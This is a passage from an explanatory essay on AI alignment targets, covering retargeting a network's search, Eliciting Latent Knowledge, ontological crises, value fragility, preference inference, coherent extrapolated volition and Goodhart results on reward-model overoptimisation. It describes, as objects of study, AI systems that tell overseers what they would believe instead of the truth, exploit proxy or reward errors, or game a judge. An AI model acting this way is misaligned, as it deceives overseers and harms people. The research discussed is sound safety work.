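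They then edited the plan. In levels built with a short route and a long one, they altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. With edits to the final layer, the agent itself took the long route 98.8% of the time and pushed a box along it 80.6% of the time. Random edits of the same size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. This is strong evidence that the plan controls the behaviour. But the edits changed only the route, and the agent was still trying to get the boxes onto the targets.

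Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a similar network builds its plans. The network has sets of activations laid out like the board, which the researchers call path channels. A high value on a square means a box there will move in that channel's direction. Some of the network's weights extend each path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers understood this well enough to improve the network by hand. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

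Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a "mesa-optimiser", a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Researchers had worried about such systems for years without a clear example. But the network doesn't seem to store its goal in a place where someone could replace it. Training penalised the network by 0.1 for every step, and it learned to prefer short routes, but its path channels don't record a route's length. The network tends to choose short routes because they join a box to a target sooner. The preference is built into how the planning works, so there is no separate value to change.

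The goal of reaching the targets looks equally hard to replace, since the weights that start each path respond directly to boxes and targets. Making the network register a target where there is none might send a box elsewhere, but that would change its representation of the board rather than its goal. There is no obvious edit that would make the same network keep the boxes as far apart as possible. This may tell us little about more general systems, though, because the Sokoban network had only one goal throughout training and so never needed a place to store another.

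Finding a search process may not be enough to predict behaviour either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the chess network Leela Chess Zero, argues that the network's learned priors, roughly which moves it tends to consider, can override its look-ahead. Retargeting the look-ahead in such a network would leave those priors in place.

Language-model agents are a better test, because they receive a new goal with every request and something inside them has to keep track of it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning if an internal feature represents a token (a word or part of a word) that the model hasn't reached yet, and if suppressing that feature changes what the model writes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also require the plan to shape the words leading up to the planned one. They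 found this in Qwen-3 models. A model that was going to write "accountant", for example, already had a feature for that word, which made it write "an" rather than "a". The ability grew with size, but even the largest model they studied, with 14 billion parameters, seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that whether planning information has a definite location depends on a model's size and architecture.

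Choosing a word in advance is very different from pursuing a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to what retargeting needs. It describes components, called "goal heads", that represent a model's next sub-goal several tokens before the model starts to carry it out. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, as it navigated a simple grid. The model's internal states were consistent with pursuing a goal, but copying activations from one run into another didn't reliably change its behaviour. Researchers can therefore detect something that looks like a goal in language models and redirect a plan in a Sokoban network, but these studies don't demonstrate a general planner whose goal can be replaced. All of these systems are small by the standards of 2026,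 and larger ones may be organised differently.

### The wrong neighbour

Even if researchers could replace the goal, they would still have to choose the right concept, and the wrong one might pass all their tests. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) gives the best-known example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The AI's internal model might represent the theft, but the people watching would see nothing wrong. So they train a "reporter", a second system that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

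Training could produce a "direct translator", which answers according to what the AI's model represents as true. It could also produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that answer. The trainers can only check the reporter in cases they understand, and in those cases both versions give the same correct answers. But when the thief fools the cameras, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the labels contain mistakes that people would predictably make, the human simulator will score better in training, just as approval beat values in the calculation above.

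In the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that near neighbours should be rare because natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another. This would explain how people learn a word from a few examples. Two people might define snow slightly differently while having the same notion of it. The argument is reasonable, and if it is right, researchers needn't worry about thousands of minor variations on a concept. But it doesn't help with the human simulator, because "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" are quite distinct ideas, and both are useful for predicting people. To tell them apart, researchers would need evidence other than the reporter's answers, such as an understanding of how the network computes those answers.

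### When the model of the world changes

A correct target may also stop making sense as the AI learns more, as a goal of conserving phlogiston would have after the discovery of oxygen. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. One approach he considered was to find a mapping between the agent's old and new world models that makes the effects of actions as similar as possible, then use it to transfer the agent's utilities to the new model.

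A robot might model a corridor as three squares in a row, with a utility of 1 for being in the middle square and 0 for the others. It then learns that the corridor really has four squares. The ends of the old model match the ends of the new one, because both are next to walls. But either of the two inner squares could be the old middle, and because they are mirror images of each other, a method based only on how movement works gives no reason to prefer one. If the designer cared about the middle square because it had a charger, one of the new squares is right and the other is useless, but the old utility function has no information about which is which.

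People have had the same trouble with concepts that matter to them. Before ventilators, a person whose brain had permanently stopped working would soon lose their heartbeat too, so people could use "alive" without distinguishing brain function from heartbeat. Once machines could keep the heart going, doctors and lawmakers had to decide which of the two they had cared about, and they couldn't settle that just by learning more physiology.

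Wentworth points out that many concepts survive this kind of discovery. When people saw cells in wood under a microscope, they learned something new about trees and still believed that wood came from them. A natural abstraction should usually survive because the same information remains useful for prediction after the details change. But this protects a concept only if people valued it for that usefulness. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth himself warns that the target may not survive unless the AI is competent enough to handle such changes well.

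### How the plan stands

By the end of 2023, retargeting had become the second half of Wentworth's main plan. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes a typical way things might go well. Researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably, then look through an AI's concepts for a good target and retarget the search.

Wentworth didn't think existing methods were good enough to skip the first part. One well-known technique, ROME, edits what a model has learned by finding a simple component of its weights that seems to correspond to a concept and adjusting it. Wentworth objected that such components always mix several unrelated concepts. In his view, this happens because researchers decide in advance what the natural unit is, whether a neuron, a direction or a piece of a weight matrix, when they should discover it from the network and its training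 data. They also need a precise way to express the human side of the translation. If they label an internal concept "honesty", for example, they have to check that it matches what people mean by the word.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* keeps this outline and divides the work on abstraction into two parts. Wentworth and Lorell have worked mostly on the "territory-first" part, which looks for properties of physical systems, such as the chaos in a gas, that make certain summaries useful to any observer. In the "mind-first" part, researchers would train different networks on images or video of the real world and look for general laws about how patterns in the data end up inside the networks. Retargeting depends more directly on the mind-first part, because someone has to recognise the target in a network, but Wentworth and Lorell have made less progress there.

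One reader of the update thought that better interpretability would still leave the plan without a target. Concepts such as love and humour may be natural for human minds but much less natural for an AI with a different architecture. How people's values change as they learn and reflect also seems to depend on how their minds work, so an AI that started with a copy of our present values might develop them in a direction we would reject. The reader concluded that the AI would need an indirect target, like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. But an AI is unlikely to form that concept just by predicting the world, and the reader found it hard to imagine how anyone would point a search process at it.

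## The case that human values have no definition to find

Researchers can write down human values, or locate them inside a network, only if those values are something definite. Sceptics accept that people care about things, but doubt that these concerns add up to a single function of the state of the world, or that anyone could recover the function if it existed.

### Leaving one thing out

Yudkowsky argues that a full description of human values would be very long and that a nearly complete one could be worthless. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted pleasant feelings, but didn't care whether they were about anything real, would feel as if it were making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. A mind that placed no value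 on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

Yudkowsky argues that a clever AI would not necessarily acquire boredom. A mind has to try new things to find better options, but an efficient optimiser explores only as much as it needs to. If it had 1,000 experiences to choose from and each took a second, it could try them all in 17 minutes and then repeat the best one for billions of years. People want novelty for its own sake because evolution turned a useful strategy into an emotion, and most other ways of producing a mind would not do the same.

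Arbital argues that values don't reduce to one another, using the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. An AI that cared only about happiness and had little power might give people more freedom, because that would make them slightly happier. With much more power, it would have options that produce more happiness, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

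Arbital also argues that we should expect attempts to find a short formula for human values to fail, because most long strings have no short description. Programs of 990 bytes or less can generate fewer than one in 10²⁴ of all possible 1,000-byte strings. But this applies to strings picked at random, and values came from evolution and culture. They could look complicated and still have a short description, just as a long table of planetary positions can be calculated from a few laws. The failure of actual attempts, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure, is better evidence against a short formula.

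How fragile values are depends on how they combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI perfects nine of them and leaves the tenth at 0. The future's value is 0.9 if the scores are averaged, but 0 if they are multiplied. The example of discoveries that nobody enjoys suggests multiplying. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, however, Yudkowsky represented human drives as a sum of 245 parts and asked what would happen if programmers gave an AI only ten of them. Even when values add, leaving some out can lead to a terrible future if the missing parts can go far below zero, as when an AI keeps people safe by taking away all their liberty.

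The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the argument in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). He repeats the researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's omissions are very particular, so they don't show that small errors in general would ruin the future. Goodhart's law suggests a more general argument, that a slightly wrong utility function may diverge from the right one at the extremes, where a powerful optimiser would end up. Carlsmith doesn't think this is airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the two functions diverge.

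He also points out that the argument applies to people. Some of his friends think repeating one perfect experience forever, or living in a machine that simulates a good life, would be fine. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy almost everything of value if they had enough power. So either most people are as dangerous to one another as a misaligned AI would be, or some error in values is tolerable. Carlsmith expects many people would do far better than an AI that filled the universe with paperclips. That seems right, so fragility is a strong argument against writing the formula by hand but a much weaker one against learning an approximate version.

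### Concepts an AI might not share

An AI can learn human values only if it can represent the concepts they involve. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to trace most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to a single belief. He guesses that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for the concepts that matter. Yudkowsky had previously written that whatever is inside GPT-3 is very likely "incredibly alien".

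Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be entirely reasonable if the hypothesis were false. If human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's own terms, developers couldn't give it human values. They also couldn't rely on it to follow instructions, because it wouldn't accurately represent what their words meant. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would be using its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted the concept but needed fewer resources. Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

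Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to match ours less well when they are about what one can do with things, and much less well when their boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. He calls this last kind reflective. "Easy to understand" is an example, because how easy a proof is depends on the reader as well as the proof. An AI that doesn't experience effort might sort proofs differently. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility heavily reflective.

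Another commenter argued that this shouldn't stop an AI from learning about human values, since it would need them to predict human behaviour. Representing the values that people struggle to put into words would also help, just as knowing the answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. A different reader noted that an AI with completely alien concepts couldn't understand our science books and would have to rediscover everything slowly. This is a good objection to the extreme version of the view, but Yudkowsky's reply had already allowed for shared concepts in physics.

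Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning could reliably make an AI pursue what its builders wanted, even if the AI had an adequate concept of it, and he said this was probably a larger disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, but that a method such as retargeting the search might. Evidence that networks share our concepts would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved, because they also disagree about whether anyone will find a way to use those concepts as goals.

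### Caring about things as one imagines them

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth raises a difficulty that would remain even if an AI understood people very well. He notes that people care about things like trees and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. In statistical terms, their values are a function of latent variables in their own world models. But people also want those things to go well in reality, not just to believe that they are going well. Both conditions are hard to satisfy if nothing in the world matches the variable, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts.

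The same problem can arise with friends. Suppose Ana has exchanged letters with Ben for years and wants him to be happy. Her world model contains a variable H for Ben's happiness, from 0 to 10, and her utility rises with H. She can't observe H, so she estimates it from the letters. An AI trying to help her then discovers that two sisters, Vera and Nina, invented Ben. Vera, whose happiness is 8, writes nine letters out of ten. Nina, whose happiness is 2, writes the rest, including the latest.

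The AI shouldn't maximise Ana's estimate of H, because it could do that by forging cheerful letters. If it adopts her world model, it will try to help a man who doesn't exist. But its own, more accurate model has no variable that is clearly H. It could use the sisters' average happiness, which is 5, or weight the average by how many letters each has written, which gives 7.4, or use the happiness of whoever wrote last, which is 2. The choice affects whom it helps. Making Vera one point happier raises the simple average by 0.5 and the weighted one by 0.9, but doesn't change the third measure, because her sister wrote last. Ana's utility function doesn't determine which measure is right, because she never imagined that Ben might be two people.

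Her past choices may not settle it either. Wentworth points out that even a perfectly rational person's behaviour leaves their values underdetermined, because people care about things they can't affect. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, without ever finding out or being able to help. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls predicting such values from a limited sample of behaviour the "value generalization problem". He argues that human values have a generative structure. If so, an AI might use the more general concerns that do affect someone's choices to infer how much they care about a stranger.

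Wentworth thinks many latent variables, such as those for trees, do correspond to something real. If the things people care about are natural abstractions, most of them will have counterparts in any good world model, and cases like Ben will be exceptions. Wentworth later put the chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more.

That figure covers only the objects of people's values, and he is agnostic about the values themselves. Two people can have the same concepts of liberty and safety but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. An AI could therefore understand everything Ana cares about and still not know what she wants.

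### Why behaviour fits many sets of preferences

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that we can't work out what people want by watching what they do unless we also make assumptions about how they make mistakes.

They describe a person's situation as a set of states S and a set of actions A. A reward function R scores each action in each state from −1 to 1 by how much the person wants it. A policy π specifies what the person does in each state. A planner p is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to work out p and R.

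Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

For example, suppose Mia leaves her phone alone in the morning and picks it up at bedtime. There are two states and two actions, and at least five explanations fit her behavior. In the table, the reward for leaving the phone alone comes first, followed by the reward for picking it up.

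| Explanation | How Mia chooses | Morning | Bedtime | What would help her, if this were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Picks the better action in the morning; always picks up the phone at bedtime | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | No phone at either time |
| Rational | Always picks the better action | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Phone at bedtime only |
| Perverse | Always picks the worse action | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Phone in the morning only |
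| Reversed | Picks the worse action in the morning; always picks up the phone at bedtime | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Phone at both times |
| Indifferent | Follows her routine whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Nothing in particular |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching Mia for longer can't rule any of them out. But the recommendations that follow from them cover every possible combination of phone and no phone.

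Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Applying p to R produces the policy, so no pair (p, R) can be much simpler than the policy itself. The rational, perverse and indifferent explanations are always among the simplest because they are barely more complicated than the policy. The reward function in the rational one, for instance, just gives a score of 1 to whatever Mia does.

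The realistic and reversed explanations are about equally complicated, because changing the signs of both the planner and the reward turns one into the other. So we can't tell whether a person wants something or its opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic explanation of a human is considerably more complicated than the trivial ones. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the size of every such bias. It also has to classify some behaviour as mistaken, and people disagree about which behaviour that is, sometimes even with their own earlier judgements. If this took an extra 1,000 bits, and each bit halved an explanation's initial probability,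 the realistic explanation would start out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than a trivial one. The conjecture is plausible but unproven, although the problem with reversed preferences doesn't depend on it.

A different measure of simplicity might do better, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that accounting for a program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Someone could also design a programming language in which the realistic explanation is very short, but they would already need to know the explanation to do so.

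The best reply is that people work out one another's preferences every day and often agree. Most of us would guess that Mia wants to sleep and has a bad habit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation alone. If researchers could identify a small set of these, an AI might learn the rest from data. Asking Mia what she wants still requires such assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour, and the listener has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

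Looking inside her head might help more. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confident manner that his hand is better. Someone who could read her thoughts could tell which it was, because the two calculations are different. But they would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented winning, which is a version of the pointers problem. The theorem therefore shows that researchers need either the right assumptions or evidence about how the mind works, not that people have no definite preferences.

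### Values that change on reflection

Even an exact copy of someone's present values might not be enough, because people revise their values as they learn and argue. The reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* objected that this process, like the concepts of love and humour, may depend on having a mind built like ours. A joke is funny because of its effect on the listener. Similarly, shame or sympathy may lead a person to give up a belief about how to treat others, while a mind with the same belief but neither feeling might keep it.

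An AI can learn a concept even if it isn't natural for the AI's own purposes. Few aliens would think of the shape of a human hand, but any that made gloves for us would soon learn it. An AI trained on human writing has a similar reason to learn about love. But it might learn several versions of "human values". *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* argues that some versions are more natural than others, and that an AI would probably use the most natural one. The post also guesses, though, that this version would be only something like a minimal summary of the values we would be happy for a powerful system to optimise.

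The usual answer to the problem of changing values is to aim at the result of the change. Yudkowsky explains his version, coherent extrapolated volition, with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and decides on box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition" is for box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extends this to what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to hate less and would then be horrified by the idea, killing Steve isn't part of his volition.

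The proposal uses three terms to describe how uncertain an extrapolation is. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable, "muddle" means the person's wishes contradict one another, and "distance" means the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. If there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky doesn't define the extrapolation itself. He calls it "something complicated" and the procedure a "dynamic". He jokes that the same name could apply to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Programmers would have to supply an initial dynamic good enough to work out which dynamic people would prefer. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting points might lead to different final versions, each of which endorses itself.

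The diamond example also assumes an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. To conclude that Fred wants box B, we have to treat his choice of A as a mistake and his desire for the diamond as a preference. That is easy with boxes, but it is much harder to decide whether a person's loyalty to their country, for example, is a value or an error they would correct on reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition depends on this distinction but doesn't provide a way to make it.

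It is also unclear whether people would agree after reflecting. Carlsmith calls such agreement a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. False beliefs about the world lead to failed predictions, but Yudkowsky himself thinks that nothing comparable corrects a choice of utility function. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday cases. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. An AI could avoid imposing one side's answer by stopping when it found such disagreements, but it would then need some other goal for those questions.

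Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues from theorems in ethics that there may be no formal definition of a good outcome that fits people's moral intuitions. A puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the difficulty. It starts with 100 people who each have a welfare of 10. Adding another 100 people with a welfare of 4, whose lives are still worth living, doesn't seem to make things worse. Giving all 200 a welfare of 8 then seems better, since it is fairer and the total rises from 1,400 to 1,600. But enough steps like these lead to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and most people think that is worse than having only the original 100 people.

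Eckersley concludes that an artificial general intelligence should not have a utility function. This goes further than the theorems, which rule out only a function that respects all the intuitions at once. People could keep a consistent function by giving up one of the intuitions, but they might still disagree about which one after much reflection.

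## The case that alignment can do without exact definitions

Nobody has an exact definition of a good translation, yet developers have trained systems that translate well by giving them examples and correcting their mistakes. Some researchers think alignment could work the same way. An AI would learn roughly what people want, and its overseers would keep correcting it without having it maximise a single formula. The usual objection is that optimising for an imperfect target leads to bad results. Researchers have studied this mathematically and experimentally, and found that whether it happens depends on the kind of error in the target.

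### Training and repeated correction

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model is only a proxy. But when the language model starts to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, people can compare those answers, and developers can use the comparisons to retrain the reward model. The reward model then only has to be accurate enough for the next stretch of training. Similarly, a walker with a slightly faulty compass will be far off course after a hundred kilometres unless she checks her position against a landmark every kilometre.

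### Values without a perfect judge

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a series of essays in 2022 that an agent doesn't need values that would lead it to judge every possible plan correctly. In one example, a mother wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about working hard, or she could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgment, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, and the cleverer he is, the more he will find. If he cares about hard work itself, he may have only a vague idea of what it is, and he might mistake some bizarre plan for it. But he isn't searching for that plan, and he has a reason to avoid anything that might confuse him.

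This is a good argument against building an AI that searches for whatever plan a separate judge will rate most highly. It is less helpful for working out how to produce the first boy. The mother has only her own judgement to train him with, and she can't use it to tell the two boys apart, just as the trainers in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* couldn't tell the direct translator from the human simulator. A very capable AI would also consider far more plans than a schoolboy, so its rough concepts would have to work in stranger situations, even if it never tried to exploit those concepts.

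Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, doubts that there is a perfect target for alignment. In *The AI is the model*, he recalls that he once hoped to extract something like a utility function from people and plug it into a separate planner. He gave this up partly because an AI that predicts the world in terms of atoms has nothing in its model that corresponds to "Charlie wants to go to the gym". To see him as wanting this, it needs a simpler model that contains a Charlie, a gym and the idea of going somewhere. Several such models might be reasonable, and the atoms don't determine which is right.

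Steiner also thinks values and planning would be hard to separate. People care about how long things last and how they change, so a utility function would have to rank whole histories of the world, and it would be too large to write out. The planner would instead have to keep querying the AI's model of people. If developers trained the two parts together, each would adapt to the other until neither made sense alone. Steiner therefore expects a well-aligned AI's values to be spread through the whole system.

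If he is right, researchers could not retarget an AI by replacing one component. The Sokoban network is a small example, since its preference for short routes was part of how it planned. But a threat remains even without a single true utility function. There may be several reasonable accounts of what Charlie wants, but a plan that locks him in the gym for life is bad according to all of them.

### Principles and judgement

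Anthropic uses a written description of good character to train its Claude models. The version it published in January 2026, which it calls a constitution, mostly gives reasons rather than rules, because the company expects good judgement to work better in unforeseen situations. Anthropic gives no special definition of words such as "good" and "ethical", and asks the model to take them in their ordinary sense.

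The constitution contains a few fixed prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. It also asks the model to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its broader ethical judgement, because training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. This priority makes sense only for a system whose values might be wrong, so it suits a developer who doesn't expect to get them exactly right.

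People teach values to children in much the same way, and few parents define honesty first. But the method relies on the model having concepts close to ours, and someone or something still has to judge whether its answers fit the document, and that judgement is also a proxy. The model's respect for oversight is supposed to protect against flaws in its values, but it also comes from training, so it might be just as flawed.

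### How much an imperfect target can cost

Maximising a proxy that is never wrong by more than ε costs at most 2ε, and the proof is short. Let U(x) be the true utility of a plan x and P(x) its score on the proxy. Let b be the plan with the highest true utility and c the plan with the highest proxy score. Then

U(c) ≥ P(c) − ε ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because c has the highest proxy score, so P(c) is at least P(b). If utility runs from 0 to 100 and the proxy is never wrong by more than 1 point, then maximising the proxy gives a utility at most 2 points below the best possible, however powerful the optimiser is.

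A proxy can fail badly only if it is badly wrong about some plan that the optimiser can reach. Optimisation finds plans where the error is already large, rather than making small errors grow.

An error that looks small can still be large relative to the reward available. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows this with an agent that gets stuck on the way to its goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, but each visit commits the agent to 10,000 steps with no reward, so the true reward averages about 0.01 per step. Now suppose the proxy also gives a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's reward, for every step the agent spends at a stepping stone along the way. An agent that maximises the proxy will stay at the stepping stone forever. The bound still holds because the agent loses only about 0.01 per step, but that is all the true reward it could have earned.

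### Leaving something out

Omitting something people care about is a common way to get a large error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that compete for limited resources. People want more of every attribute, but the proxy includes only some of them. If an AI optimises the proxy until the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and raise its score.

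Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose none of them can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 16. The designers tell it to maximise revenue plus engagement, which are easier to measure. Utility may rise at first, perhaps to the maximum of 20, where each attribute is 5. But the system will continue until revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the others are zero, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

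The damage depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility can end up below any level you choose if the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough. Their proof assumes compactness, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) that compactness is the wrong condition. He considers a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative. True utility is x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. An AI that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. This is worse than a starting point with 3 of each, but slightly better than one with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both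 cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimisation makes things worse. It also fails for every utility function that has a worst possible level, although proxies can clearly go wrong in those cases too.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave us worse off than if we had done nothing. In his example, a university department measures research success by counting publications. The department might gain by publishing slightly less significant papers more often, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether. Actual Balance is a much more natural condition than compactness, and many real measures probably satisfy it.

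Neth argues against maximising proxies, but he accepts that we often can't avoid using them, because nobody can write down a complete utility function. He concludes that any method that maximises a fixed function faces problems. This gives defenders of approximate targets a reason to avoid maximisation, but no reason to think their targets are safe. His results also apply only in the long run, and they don't establish how far we can optimise a given proxy before it starts to do harm.

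### Rare but enormous errors

A proxy may include everything that matters and still contain random errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome of optimising such a proxy depends on how often extreme errors occur. Let a plan's proxy score be V + X, where V is its true value and X is an independent error. One simple way to optimise is to reject every plan that scores below some threshold.

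Suppose V follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the error follows the same distribution, value and error contribute equally to a high score on average. A heavy-tailed error takes extreme values much more often than a normal one. For example, let the error always be at least 1, and let it exceed any larger number x with probability 1/x³. The table shows the average true value of the plans that pass each threshold.

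| Proxy score above | Average value with normal errors | Average value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold helps at first, but raising it further undoes nearly all the benefit. The chance that a plan's true value exceeds 10 is less than one in 10²³, while the chance that its error does is one in 1,000. So almost every plan that scores above 10 does so because of its error, and its true value is probably ordinary.

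Kwa and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. If the error has a heavy tail and the value has a sufficiently lighter one, the gain in value disappears as the threshold rises. If extreme errors are rare enough and value has no upper limit, average value rises without limit. Both results assume that value and error are independent.

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They usually measure the distance by KL divergence, which compares how likely the two versions are to give each answer. The penalty may not help when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before almost all the time but very occasionally give an answer that is mistakenly given an enormous score. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high with almost no penalty. Capping the reward would prevent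 this, but it could introduce a new error where extreme outcomes matter, as in financial trading.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores of the language model's sequences roughly followed a normal distribution, and an automated search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme. This is mildly reassuring, but a sample of 16,000 can easily miss the rare answers that matter most.

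The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In their example, the proxy makes errors only on plans with a true value between −1 and 1, and those errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. It scores every other plan perfectly. One of these mediocre plans needs an error of about 9 or 10 to score 10. That is unlikely, but an accurately scored plan with a true value of 10 is far less likely. Almost all the top scorers are therefore mediocre plans, whose true value can't exceed 1, even though the errors average zero and have no heavy tail.

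### What over-optimisation looks like in practice

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements with GPT-3 models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

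They optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they had the language model write n answers and kept the one the small reward model scored highest. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to earn a higher score. In both cases the true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the true score for each method, using d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

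- Best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. In best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, d = α/β. With reinforcement learning, the score falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

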